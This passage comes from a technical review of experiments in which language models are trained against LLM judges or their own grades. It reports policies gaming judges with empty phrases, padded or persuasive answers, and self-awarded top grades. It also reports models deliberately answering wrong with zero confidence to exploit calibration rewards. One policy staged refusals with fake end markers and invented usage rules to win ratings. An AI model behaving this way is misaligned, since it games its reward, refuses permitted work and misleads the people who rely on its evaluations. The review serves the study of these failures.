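Some of the supporting figures, including the re-scoring by the starting judge, come from a subset of 128 test questions, so an accuracy near 0.3 has a standard error of about four points. That error is too small to explain a rise in F from 0.65 to 0.89, but it makes comparisons between model sizes uncertain.

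Results also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions. In three seeds, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and F rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, acceptance did not rise. Whether a short training run produces answers that the judge wrongly accepts therefore seems to depend partly on chance. The inflated runs wrote longer answers, 40 to 44% of which hit the length limit, whereas Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter. A monitor that checked only for longer answers would have missed the Qwen case.

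The objection about suppressed reasoning does not apply to Zhou's programming test, because Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length before writing its programs. It wrote 16 for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The judge then picked the program it rated highest, and unit tests hidden from the judge determined which programs were correct. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the judge's approval of its pick rose far more than the pick's quality. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of picks that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

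When Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the gap at 16 candidates was 0.378. The wording of the instruction mattered even more than the judge's size. Llama-3.1-8B accepted too few programs under a strict instruction and had a gap of −0.106, but its gap was +0.722 under a lenient one, even though the programs and their test results were identical.

### Empty answers and staged refusals

A policy can also stop attempting the task. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's average response fell below 30 tokens because it had begun to answer with only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these responses, even though it was given the correct answer and only had to compare them with it. Gupta and Joshi report that "Thought process:" eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

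Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such strings on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 under 1%. Qwen2.5-72B also accepted a single colon on about half of the questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted "Thought process:" only 12% of the time, so larger judges are not necessarily harder to fool. Letting the judge reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

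A check before training can easily miss such strings, because a normal policy almost never writes them, but they matter once the search reaches them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained against a yes-or-no judge on a set of mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten seeds, mostly into empty answers. The collapse began within about 170 steps. Zhou's tidy but wrong solutions are harder to deal with than empty answers, which a simple filter can catch.

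Deception of this kind can carry over to stronger judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on general instructions, where there is no right answer and the judge rates overall quality. It used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, and trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings. These judges then stayed fixed while the policies trained against them. The judges that gave a rating without reasoning first, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all failed. Most policies eventually got the top rating of 9 from these judges, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the policies first rose and then fell, and larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

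Using judges that reasoned before rating only appeared to solve the problem. The resulting policies also got high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found a trick. The policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, refused the request, inserted a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a usage rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public creative writing benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. The judging prompt already contained rules against such tricks. A stronger judge's approval therefore can't replace ground truth, even when that judge had no part in the training reward.

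### Countdown puzzles and integrals

The results are better on tasks where checking an answer takes little work. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. A solution can be checked with a few lines of arithmetic, though finding one takes search. A frozen copy of the original model served as the judge throughout the run. It saw only the text inside the policy's answer tags, so the policy could not sway it with commentary. A program evaluated the expressions to provide the ground truth.

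Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, from a simple question to an explicit list of requirements. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four. Under three of them, the policy later learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the share of wrong answers rejected dropped sharply and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward. This did not happen under the most explicit prompt. With that prompt, the policy gained about 20% over its starting performance, the same as a policy trained on the program's verdicts, and the two reward curves had similar shapes.

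So a frozen copy of a small model can supply a sound reward. But the researchers wrote the successful prompt by revising earlier ones to reduce false positives, and they had a program that identified false answers. Without it, all four prompts would have looked equally good at the start, and the researchers would have seen high rewards from the three that failed.

The same study also used a set of integrals with known solutions. The judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones, but the policy still improved on both training and test problems. The false-positive rate rose gradually during the run. Some of these apparent errors were correct integrals in a format that the checking program could not read, so the judge's real error rate was probably lower. Error rates of 10% in each direction give a discrimination of 0.8, a far better starting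 point than the 0.31 of Zhou's judge.

In a further run, the policy trained on integrals it had generated, again with a frozen judge. Its score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose 8 points to 43% and then leveled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the judge's limits. They point out that the policy overtook GPT-4o, which scored 42%, but one point means little on an exam of 20 problems. A more interesting run used GPT-4o to judge a policy that was already better than it at these integrals. That policy went from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped the run to save money. Evidently, a judge can help train a policy that outperforms it, provided that checking is easier than solving.

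In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also trained models on Countdown, using the models' own verdicts as rewards. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agreed with the true verdict. It dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The researchers interpret the dip as an attempt to exploit the judge and the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles.

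This is weaker evidence for a robust judge than it appears. He and colleagues say that the model evaluates its own solutions, which leaves open whether the judge kept its starting weights or changed with the policy. If it changed, the recovery could be the judge's doing. If it stayed fixed, reward accuracy can recover without any improvement in how the judge handles wrong answers. In terms of the policy's accuracy A and the judge's true-positive rate T, reward accuracy is

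AT + (1 − A)(1 − F)

Suppose the judge is very lenient, with T at 0.95 and F at 0.90. Reward accuracy is then 0.27 if the policy solves 20% of the puzzles and 0.61 if it solves 60%. It rises because fewer wrong answers remain for the judge to accept. The increase in correct solutions is the sounder result because a program checks the solutions by evaluating the expressions.

He and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt mattered more for some models than for others. They compared a prompt adapted from Simonds and colleagues with a stricter one that told the judge to reject empty or malformed expressions at once and not to look for its own solution. Qwen3-1.7B without instruction tuning learned only under the stricter prompt. The instruction-tuned version learned under both, going from above 60% correct to above 80%.

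### Why leniency costs more than strictness

During training against a fixed judge, lenient errors (accepting wrong answers) tend to multiply, while strict errors (rejecting right ones) tend to disappear. After a lenient error, the update makes the wrong answer more common, so the judge receives more answers like it and accepts those too. After a strict error, the update makes the right answer less common, but the policy can still earn the reward by giving the same answer in another form.

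Egashira and colleagues observed a policy adapting to an overly strict checker in this way. The checker rejected correct answers that contained a common mark of mathematical formatting. The policy stopped using the mark, learned more slowly at first, and ended up about as accurate as one trained with a correct checker. If a judge rejects every right answer to a question, the policy cannot adapt and learns nothing from that question, but it is not pushed toward false answers either.

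In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in a task where they could compute the true reward of every output. In each case, permission rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible. Only 124,416 cases are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each. The true score ranges from 0 to 1, apart from small deductions, and is high when the model names those features and leaves out the rest.

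The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against various degraded checkers. An exact checker also scored every output, but its scores were not used in training. The model's true score on new rules started at 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two seeds.

| What the training reward measured | Direction of its errors | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
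| The exact score | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | Lenient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Whether the features that matter are named, with no penalty for extras | Lenient | 0.692 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | Lenient | 0.714 |
| The score with each feature misread 15% of the time | Strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The score under a set of rules with one rule missing | Strict | 0.875, 0.840 |
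| The score with a language model reading off the named features | Slightly strict | 0.865 |

Naming every feature always passes the sufficiency check in the second row, because it always settles the decision, and the model learned to exploit this. The average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. At the end of the first run, the faulty checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The check without a penalty for extra features led to the same padding. The check on the decision alone failed because it was too lenient. It gave nearly every output full marks almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal.

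The missing rule did little harm because it lowered scores without much changing which of two explanations scored higher, and the update depends on that ranking. To compare the checkers, Arunkumar and colleagues defined damage as the true score lost relative to training on the exact reward, and fitted

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the probability that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half, and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed. The constant β was 1.81 for lenient checkers and 0.77 for strict ones, so the same amount of wrong ranking reaching the updates did 2.3 times as much damage with a lenient checker as with a strict one.

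The table also shows that strictness can do harm. Misreading 15% of the features hurt the model about as much as the sufficiency check did, because the noise affected every step, while the sufficiency check gave no signal in a third to almost half of the steps. At the same error rate, strict errors do less harm than lenient ones, but a checker that makes enough of them can still leave a model worse than it started.

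In repeat runs with other software and a second model, the sufficiency check did damage in all ten cases, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage was smaller than in the original runs, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22. Lenient errors were again the more damaging kind, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The language-model judge in the last row did no harm, but it was tested in only a single run, and its task was much easier than deciding whether an answer is true. It only had to identify which features an explanation named, and the exact program did the rest.

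The asymmetry depends on errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and it mostly disappears when the errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomly flipped unit-test verdicts during training on programming tasks. The best average test score was 0.878 with 50% lenient and 5% strict errors, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. Each figure comes from one seed, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference from such differences. Gupta and Joshi cite another programming experiment with random flips, in which lenient errors lowered the final score somewhat more than strict errors at equal discrimination (14.6 against 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards). Language-model judges rarely make purely random errors, so these results offer limited reassurance about training against one.

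### What separates the runs that failed from those that held

The most obvious difference between Zhou's runs and the successful ones is how easy the answers are to check. To check a Countdown answer, a judge only has to evaluate one line of arithmetic. To check a word problem, it has to redo the reasoning or trust the solution it is reading. But an easy check helps only if the judge carries it out on every output. Three of the four Countdown prompts failed, although all four used the same puzzles and model, and the judge that accepted "Solution" as an answer had the easiest check, a comparison with the answer key. Rules for malformed or empty answers are therefore useful, even if they look unnecessary while the policy still behaves normally.

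The policy's starting accuracy matters because it affects how much of the reward goes to right answers and how much to errors the judge accepts. On the integrals, the starting policy was right 54% of the time once the researchers allowed for formatting, so most of what the judge accepted was correct. In Zhou's main experiment, most of it was wrong. High accuracy also limits how large the gap can become. But a policy needs some competence to find and reproduce an exploit, so a failure to exploit the judge may only mean that the policy is still too weak. In one of the repeat runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, a small model called Phi-3.5-mini did not exploit the sufficiency check when its starting score was 0.672. After longer preparatory training had raised this score to 0.764, the check did significant damage.

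The judge's initial leniency is a less reliable warning sign. It fits the broad pattern, since the integrals judge began with an F of about 0.10 and Zhou's judge with 0.65. But all four Countdown prompts began with a very low F, and Zhou's 8B judge was no harder to fool than the other three Qwen sizes, even though it was the strictest of the four at first.

None of these experiments varied the three factors independently. Zhou raised accuracy by letting the policy reason, which also changed what the judge had to read. He and colleagues' instruction-tuned model was probably better at judging as well as at solving.

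The runs also differ in length, which makes the successes harder to interpret. Arunkumar and colleagues stopped training after 150 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies trained against reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their ratings climbed steeply as they learned to stage refusals. The judge in the 150-step run might also have failed if training had continued that long.

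## Training when the judge shares weights with the policy

The reward from a frozen judge rises only if the policy writes answers that score higher. A live judge changes with every update, so the reward can also rise because the judge gives the same answers higher scores.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Let θ stand for the trained weights, π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and r_θ(x, y) for the judge's score, which depends on the same weights. The expected reward on a question is

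J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r_θ(x, y)

Both factors contain θ, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, it can be written as

∇J = E[ r_θ(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] + E[ ∇r_θ(x, y) ]

where E averages over the policy's own answers. The part that contains log π (the answer term) makes well-scored answers likelier. The part that contains ∇r (the verdict term) raises the scores of the answers the policy already gives.

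If the reward is the log-probability of "Yes", the verdict term is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the policy's own answers, all labeled "Yes". If the policy is right on a fifth of the questions, four fifths of those labels are false.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call this problem gradient coupling. They point out that both terms improve the training objective, but only better answers improve the task. They also derive how the judge's weights ought to change. Suppose the policy is the best possible one for the judge's scores under a KL penalty of strength β, and the goal is to make known good answers likelier under that policy. The gradient for the judge is then

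(1/β) · ( E_good[∇r] − E_policy[∇r] )

This raises the scores of good answers and lowers the scores of the policy's own output. The verdict term raises the scores of that output, so it has the wrong sign.

### What ordinary training code computes

Most reinforcement learning code never computes the verdict term, because the loss treats the reward as a fixed number, as in GRPO. Rentschler and Roberts use a loss of this form. Ye and colleagues take their verdicts from the pre-update weights and also treat them as constants. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, explicitly block the gradient through the reward.

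The exception is *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), in which the model writes a grade after its answer. Training reinforces the grade's tokens along with the answer's, which brings the verdict term back. Dash and colleagues say they jointly optimized the generator and judge on the judge's own reward in their unprotected run, but they don't specify whether the verdicts themselves received updates.

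Without the verdict term, training has no direct incentive to make the judge lenient. GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward, so if every answer in a group scores 0.1 higher, the advantages stay the same. Leniency can still spread, because the weights that write the answers also produce the verdicts. To first order, one update with learning rate η changes the score of an answer y′ to a question x′ by

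Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · ∇r(x′, y′) · Σ_i A_i ∇log π(y_i|x_i)

where A_i is the advantage of the training answer y_i. The score rises if the two gradients point in similar directions and falls if they point in opposite ones. The algebra doesn't settle which will happen. Learning to write a certain kind of solution might make the model readier to accept such solutions, but getting better at arithmetic might also help it find the mistakes in them.

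### Damage to the judge as a side effect

Chen and Pan ran the cleanest test of whether shared weights alone can harm a judge. Their main model, Scale-RAE, generates images and can also answer questions about them. The reward was the logit of "Yes" when the model judged whether its image matched the prompt. In one condition, the judge included the adapter being trained (a small set of added weights), while in the other it used only the original weights. Both conditions trained the same weights and were otherwise identical, with five random seeds each.

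To test whether the judge had got worse or the images had become harder to judge, the researchers built a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts before training. They then measured how often the judge scored the good image above the bad one. This rate, the AUC, fell from 0.812 to 0.630 with shared weights. It stayed at 0.812 with the frozen judge because neither the judge nor the images changed. The shared judge had therefore become worse at telling good images from bad, even though no gradient had passed through the reward. Moving the acceptance threshold would not restore this ability.

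The images also got worse in both conditions. On GenEval, a test of how faithfully images follow their prompts, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Most of the loss in image quality therefore came from the policy exploiting weaknesses that the judge already had. Sharing weights more clearly affected the gap between the model's own reward and the average score from three outside image-scoring models. After training, this gap was larger in all five runs with shared weights than in any of the five with a frozen judge.

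As a control, Chen and Pan replaced the yes-or-no judgment with a reward for how well the model could remove noise they had added to its images. Sharing weights then made no meaningful difference, so it does not damage every kind of self-supplied reward. It is uncertain how far the result extends to judgments of written answers. The yes-or-no reward was also the raw logit of "Yes". Comparing that logit with the one for "No" makes P(True) far more informative in some language models, so a normalized score might have degraded less.

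A frozen judge can also become outdated. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the judge's rank correlation with the outside scorers on current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried to update the judge by retraining it every 2,000 steps on current images that it had labeled itself. Agreement recovered each time but soon decayed again, and the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

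### Why a self-assigned grade goes to the top

The incentive is much stronger if the model states its own grade and receives that grade as its reward. If grades range from 0 to 1, a grade of 1 earns the most reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Africa and Ting prove a more general version for tasks with many steps. If the model can always take an action that yields the full reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r < 1, then taking that action is better by at least 1 − r, however much the model discounts later rewards.

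A scoring rule can remove this incentive by comparing the grade with ground truth. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the two, so the reward is −(1 − g)² for a right answer and −g² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

S(g) = −p(1 − g)² − (1 − p)g²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the grade g is 2(p − g), which is zero at g = p, so the honest probability is the best grade. With p = 0.3, for example, the average reward is −0.21 for a grade of 0.3 and −0.70 for a grade of 1.

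This requires someone other than the model to decide which answers are right. If a judge's verdict replaces ground truth, the grade that scores best is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. If that judge shares the policy's weights, the model can earn a perfect score by accepting every answer and giving each one a grade of 1.

### Confidence rewards that pay for wrong answers

Even when grades are scored against ground truth, the scoring rule can encourage wrong answers. If a model honestly grades its answer at p, the probability that the answer is correct, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model that is unsure of the right answer can therefore get the maximum reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and grading it 0.

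Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. They consider any pair of functions in which a right answer with stated confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). For honest confidence to be optimal and for better answers never to reduce the expected reward, the slopes must satisfy

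f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

and a right answer must pay at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero. The equation makes the gain and loss from a small change in c cancel exactly when c equals the true probability. The other condition ensures that a deliberate mistake never pays.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied texts. In a modified version of the text task, they removed two of the texts at random, which made some questions much harder. The table gives accuracy after training under four of their rewards, along with each reward's expected value for a model that states its true probability p of being right.

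| Reward | Expected reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | Modified text task, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | p | 0.755 | 0.394 | 0.210 |
| Brier score alone | p² − p | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | p² | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.203 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 2p² − p | 0.752 | 0.000 | 0.096 |

Training on the Brier score alone destroyed accuracy on every dataset. Adding one point for a right answer preserved it, because a calibrated model with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p², which grows as the model improves. Doubling the weight of the Brier score changes the expected reward to 2p² − p. This is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so in that range the model earns more by making a deliberate mistake with zero confidence, which earns 0. On the modified text task, accuracy fell by about half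 on the hard questions but only from 0.627 to 0.530 on the easy ones, which suggests that the model stopped trying to answer correctly mainly where its estimated chance of success was low. In some final outputs it answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

Training does not always exploit a loophole in the reward. The doubled Brier score did no harm on BigMath, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when this kind of hacking occurs. All their rewards used ground-truth labels, so the result offers a safe way to train stated confidence where such labels exist, but no protection for a model that supplies its own.

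### Grade inflation in a small experiment

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and ground truth determined the reward. In the condition they call "honest", the model also graded its answer, but ground truth still determined the reward. In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward. The prompts in the two grading conditions were identical, so any difference in results came from whether the grade was used as the reward.

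The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarize news articles in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples. The algorithm compared each reward with a moving average of earlier ones, so a sudden increase in grades produced a positive advantage. GRPO would have subtracted any increase that affected the whole group equally.

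Llama's summarization results were extreme. With self-grading, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were around 0.20. Once nearly every grade was at the maximum, the reward no longer differed from its moving average, so the model had little left to learn from.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarization, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 in the "honest" condition, where the grade did not affect the reward. The model was therefore somewhat overconfident even without an incentive to inflate its grades. It also had no incentive to correct them, which would have required a scoring rule that rewarded accurate grades. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the "honest" condition was near zero or negative.

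The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the model's overconfidence. "Accuracy" on summaries was a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A model that gives such a summary a high grade may be right. The comparison between conditions is more reliable. So is the result on film reviews, where the correct label was clear and self-grading still inflated grades by about 0.20.

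Self-grading did not always stop the model from learning the task. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. The experiment also does not show that either model lost the ability to recognize a wrong answer, because training rewarded high grades directly and the researchers did not have the models grade a fixed set of answers before and after training. A model might write "1" in the grading format and still recognize a wrong answer when asked in another way.

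### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues observed a collapse in a more realistic setting. Their policy, Command R7B, learned to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. A judge checked each response against a list of yes-or-no requirements, and the reward depended on how many the judge marked as met. The ground truth came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

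When the policy also served as the judge, with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. The judge approves nearly every requirement, so poor responses receive high rewards. They suggest two causes, gradient coupling and the biases that the generator and judge share from the start. Because of these shared biases, the responses the model produces most readily may also be those it is most likely to overrate.

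With the starting policy as a frozen judge, the score was 73.83% at step 200, practically unchanged. Larger frozen judges raised it to 82.4% and 84.0% in the same number of steps, so this judge was too weak to improve the policy. The live and frozen runs aren't matched, so they can't establish that the live judge is much more dangerous, though the results point that way. The live run lasted twice as long and came from a separate part of the study, and the frozen judge might also have failed by step 400.

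The evidence for the mechanism is indirect too. Dash and colleagues infer it from the fact that reward rose while accuracy fell, but this can also happen when a policy learns to fool an unchanged judge. They do not report the live judge's error rates on a fixed set of responses, which would show whether the judge had changed.

Universal approval also does not fully explain the 19-point fall, because it would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, and the policy should then stall at its current level. The fall suggests that either the damage happened earlier, while the judge still ranked some poor responses above better ones, or updates to the judge harmed the weights it shares with the policy. Dash and colleagues did get modest gains from self-judging in 100-step runs once they added labeled examples and a penalty on unwarranted approval.

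### Live judges that held up

Rentschler and Roberts found almost no difference between live and frozen judges. In their GSM8K experiment, the policy with a live judge rose above 90% accuracy and closely matched one trained on the answer key over six trials. A policy judged by a frozen copy of the starting model did nearly as well. They conclude that reinforcement learning has little effect on the quality of the judgments.

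That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Rentschler and Roberts compared the accuracy of the resulting policies but did not test the judges on a fixed set of answers. A judge could become more lenient without affecting the policy much, because the update subtracts each group's mean reward. It could also get somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad ones and still rank enough of them correctly. The result does show that training can work with shared weights on this task over this length of time.

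The task was favorable in other ways. The answer had to appear in a marked box, and the judge saw the extracted answer separately, so some of the early gain may have come from learning the format, which is easy to check. Accuracy also rose, which left fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. Self-judged training would lack this protection on a task where accuracy stays low.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had leveled off, the policy collapsed, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions either became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers attribute this to the judge's tendency to agree with confident statements. The outputs suggest that the policy had learned to persuade the judge, but without a fixed set of test answers it is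 impossible to tell whether the judge had also become easier to persuade.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined when the judge was a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3. Averaging over several judges also failed in long runs, but giving the judge the correct answer on a small share of questions prevented the collapse.

Ye and colleagues report better results with a live judge. In their medical experiment, the policy scored 0.446 on the hard part of HealthBench with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, and 0.486 with a live judge at the same recommended sampling temperature. It scored 0.500 with a live judge at a higher temperature.

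They also tested the live judge on fixed material during training, comparing its grades with physicians'. Agreement did not deteriorate, and by the end it had improved on most medical themes. It changed in step with the length of the model's responses, which grew during training. This is the best evidence among these studies that a live judge can stay sound, because it measures the judge separately from the policy. The judge reasoned before each verdict and had a specific requirement to check, a considerable advantage over being asked only whether an answer is true. Yuan and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that their self-rewarding model improved at judging as well as at writing responses.

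The comparisons between live and frozen judges give the following results.

| Work | Task and measure | Before training | Live judge | Frozen copy of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Instructions, IFEval | 73.9% | 55.1% at step 400 | 73.8% at step 200 |
| Chen and Pan | Images, GenEval | 49.5% | 9.4 points lower | 7.6 points lower |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Word problems, accuracy | About 30% | Above 90% | Nearly the same as live |
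| Ye and colleagues | Medical dialogues, HealthBench Hard | 0.147 | 0.486 to 0.500 | 0.446 |

In three of the four studies, the live and frozen judges led to broadly similar outcomes, good or bad. This suggests that the quality of the starting judge and the difficulty of the check often matter more than weight sharing. Sharing becomes a serious danger when training acts directly on the verdict, as it did in the self-grading experiment and possibly in the run by Dash and colleagues. A trainer can prevent this by treating every score as a constant and keeping the judge's output tokens out of the loss, but Chen and Pan's result shows that the judge can still deteriorate.

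### What happens to calibration

Few of these studies measure calibration in the strict sense, which is whether a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of being correct. Chen and Pan instead measured ranking, and Ye and colleagues measured agreement with physicians' verdicts. Rentschler and Roberts measured the policy's performance, as did Dash and colleagues.

Africa and Ting come closest. The difference between average grade and average accuracy cannot exceed the expected calibration error, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the averages. An inflation of 0.20 on film reviews therefore implies a calibration error of at least 0.20. But training rewarded this grade directly, and the result does not show what happened to P(True) in the same model.

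*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) measured calibration after training with a deliberately bad reward. Qwen3-8B received +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident wording. After 750 steps, its calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a model trained on correct trivia answers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the title.

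The small effect Sahoo found does not show that calibration is safe under self-judged rewards, because the reward came from a fixed rule about planted answers and the model never judged itself. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters, whereas a self-judged reward uses the probability that a shown answer is correct. The model was also hard to train toward sycophancy, since it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began. The small effect may mean that calibration is robust, or only that the model learned little sycophancy.

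Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, separated calibration from discrimination over five rounds of training a model on its own answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on all its answers without a judge selecting among them, and then answered the same questions again. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC only from 0.711 to 0.704.

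Training did change the model's confidence, but the usual measure barely showed it because the starting model's average confidence was already 0.963 and had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore rescaled the starting model's probabilities until they were roughly calibrated, and applied the same rescaling to the trained model. After this rescaling, the trained model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.049. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers also fell from 0.867 to 0.800, a drop that was not visible in the nearly constant AUROC.

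Training on one's own answers does not make this inevitable. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient is

E[∇log π(y|x)] = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The same identity applies to the answer term when a judge gives every answer the same score, so such a judge doesn't systematically push the model in any direction. In the experiment, the model became surer of its answers because training used each one twice and because the sampler had cut off unlikely words. When Sumit and colleagues removed both features in a single run, the average uncertainty of the generated text stayed flat. But the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions still fell 0.073 below its accuracy, so flat uncertainty in the generated text doesn't prove that calibration is stable.

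*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a clearer decline across three common methods of self-improvement. The models grew more overconfident with each iteration and ended with a large calibration error. Tan and colleagues also observed overconfidence after reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, and rewards that also scored the stated confidence reduced the bias in most cases. Overconfidence after self-judged training therefore doesn't prove that the judge caused it. Separating the judge's effect from that of reinforcement learning itself would require a comparison run with ground-truth rewards.

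P(True) can also improve calibration when training uses it as a target for the confidence that a model states in words. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) did this without any labels in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, and reduced calibration error by 56 to 78% across four small models. The method works because P(True) was already better calibrated than the stated confidence. Training moves the stated confidence up or down to match P(True), so it doesn't reward the model for a high P(True).

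## Training on the model's confidence or agreement with itself

A model can also supply its own reward without judging any answer. Majority voting samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that agree with the most common one. Other methods use token probabilities to calculate how confident the model was when it wrote an answer, and reward higher confidence. He et al. call all of these intrinsic rewards because they come entirely from the model's own output.

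### What these rewards measure

He and colleagues trained models on five such rewards.

| Reward | Score of an answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of its tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of its tokens |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token distribution |
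| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the next-token distribution |

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When the model gives one next token most of the probability, entropy is low and self-certainty is high.

P(True), by contrast, comes from a separate prompt that shows the model a finished answer, and it can conflict with all five rewards. A model may give the same wrong answer in most of its samples and still assign that answer a low P(True). It can also assign a P(True) of 0.9 to each of two contradictory answers, whereas majority voting accepts only one answer per question. Voting makes no errors on a question when the majority answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, voting accepts it and rejects every right answer.

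The four confidence rewards depend on every token, so a formulaic solution can score well even if its final answer is wrong. Majority voting compares only the final answers. This works when the answers are numbers, but many tasks have no clear rule for deciding whether two answers agree.

### How majority voting sharpens the policy

He and colleagues show that majority voting concentrates the policy on the answer it already gives most often, an effect they call sharpening. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, added up over all the solutions that lead to it. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each solution by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for all others, so a full update gives

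p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p′ puts this in terms of odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

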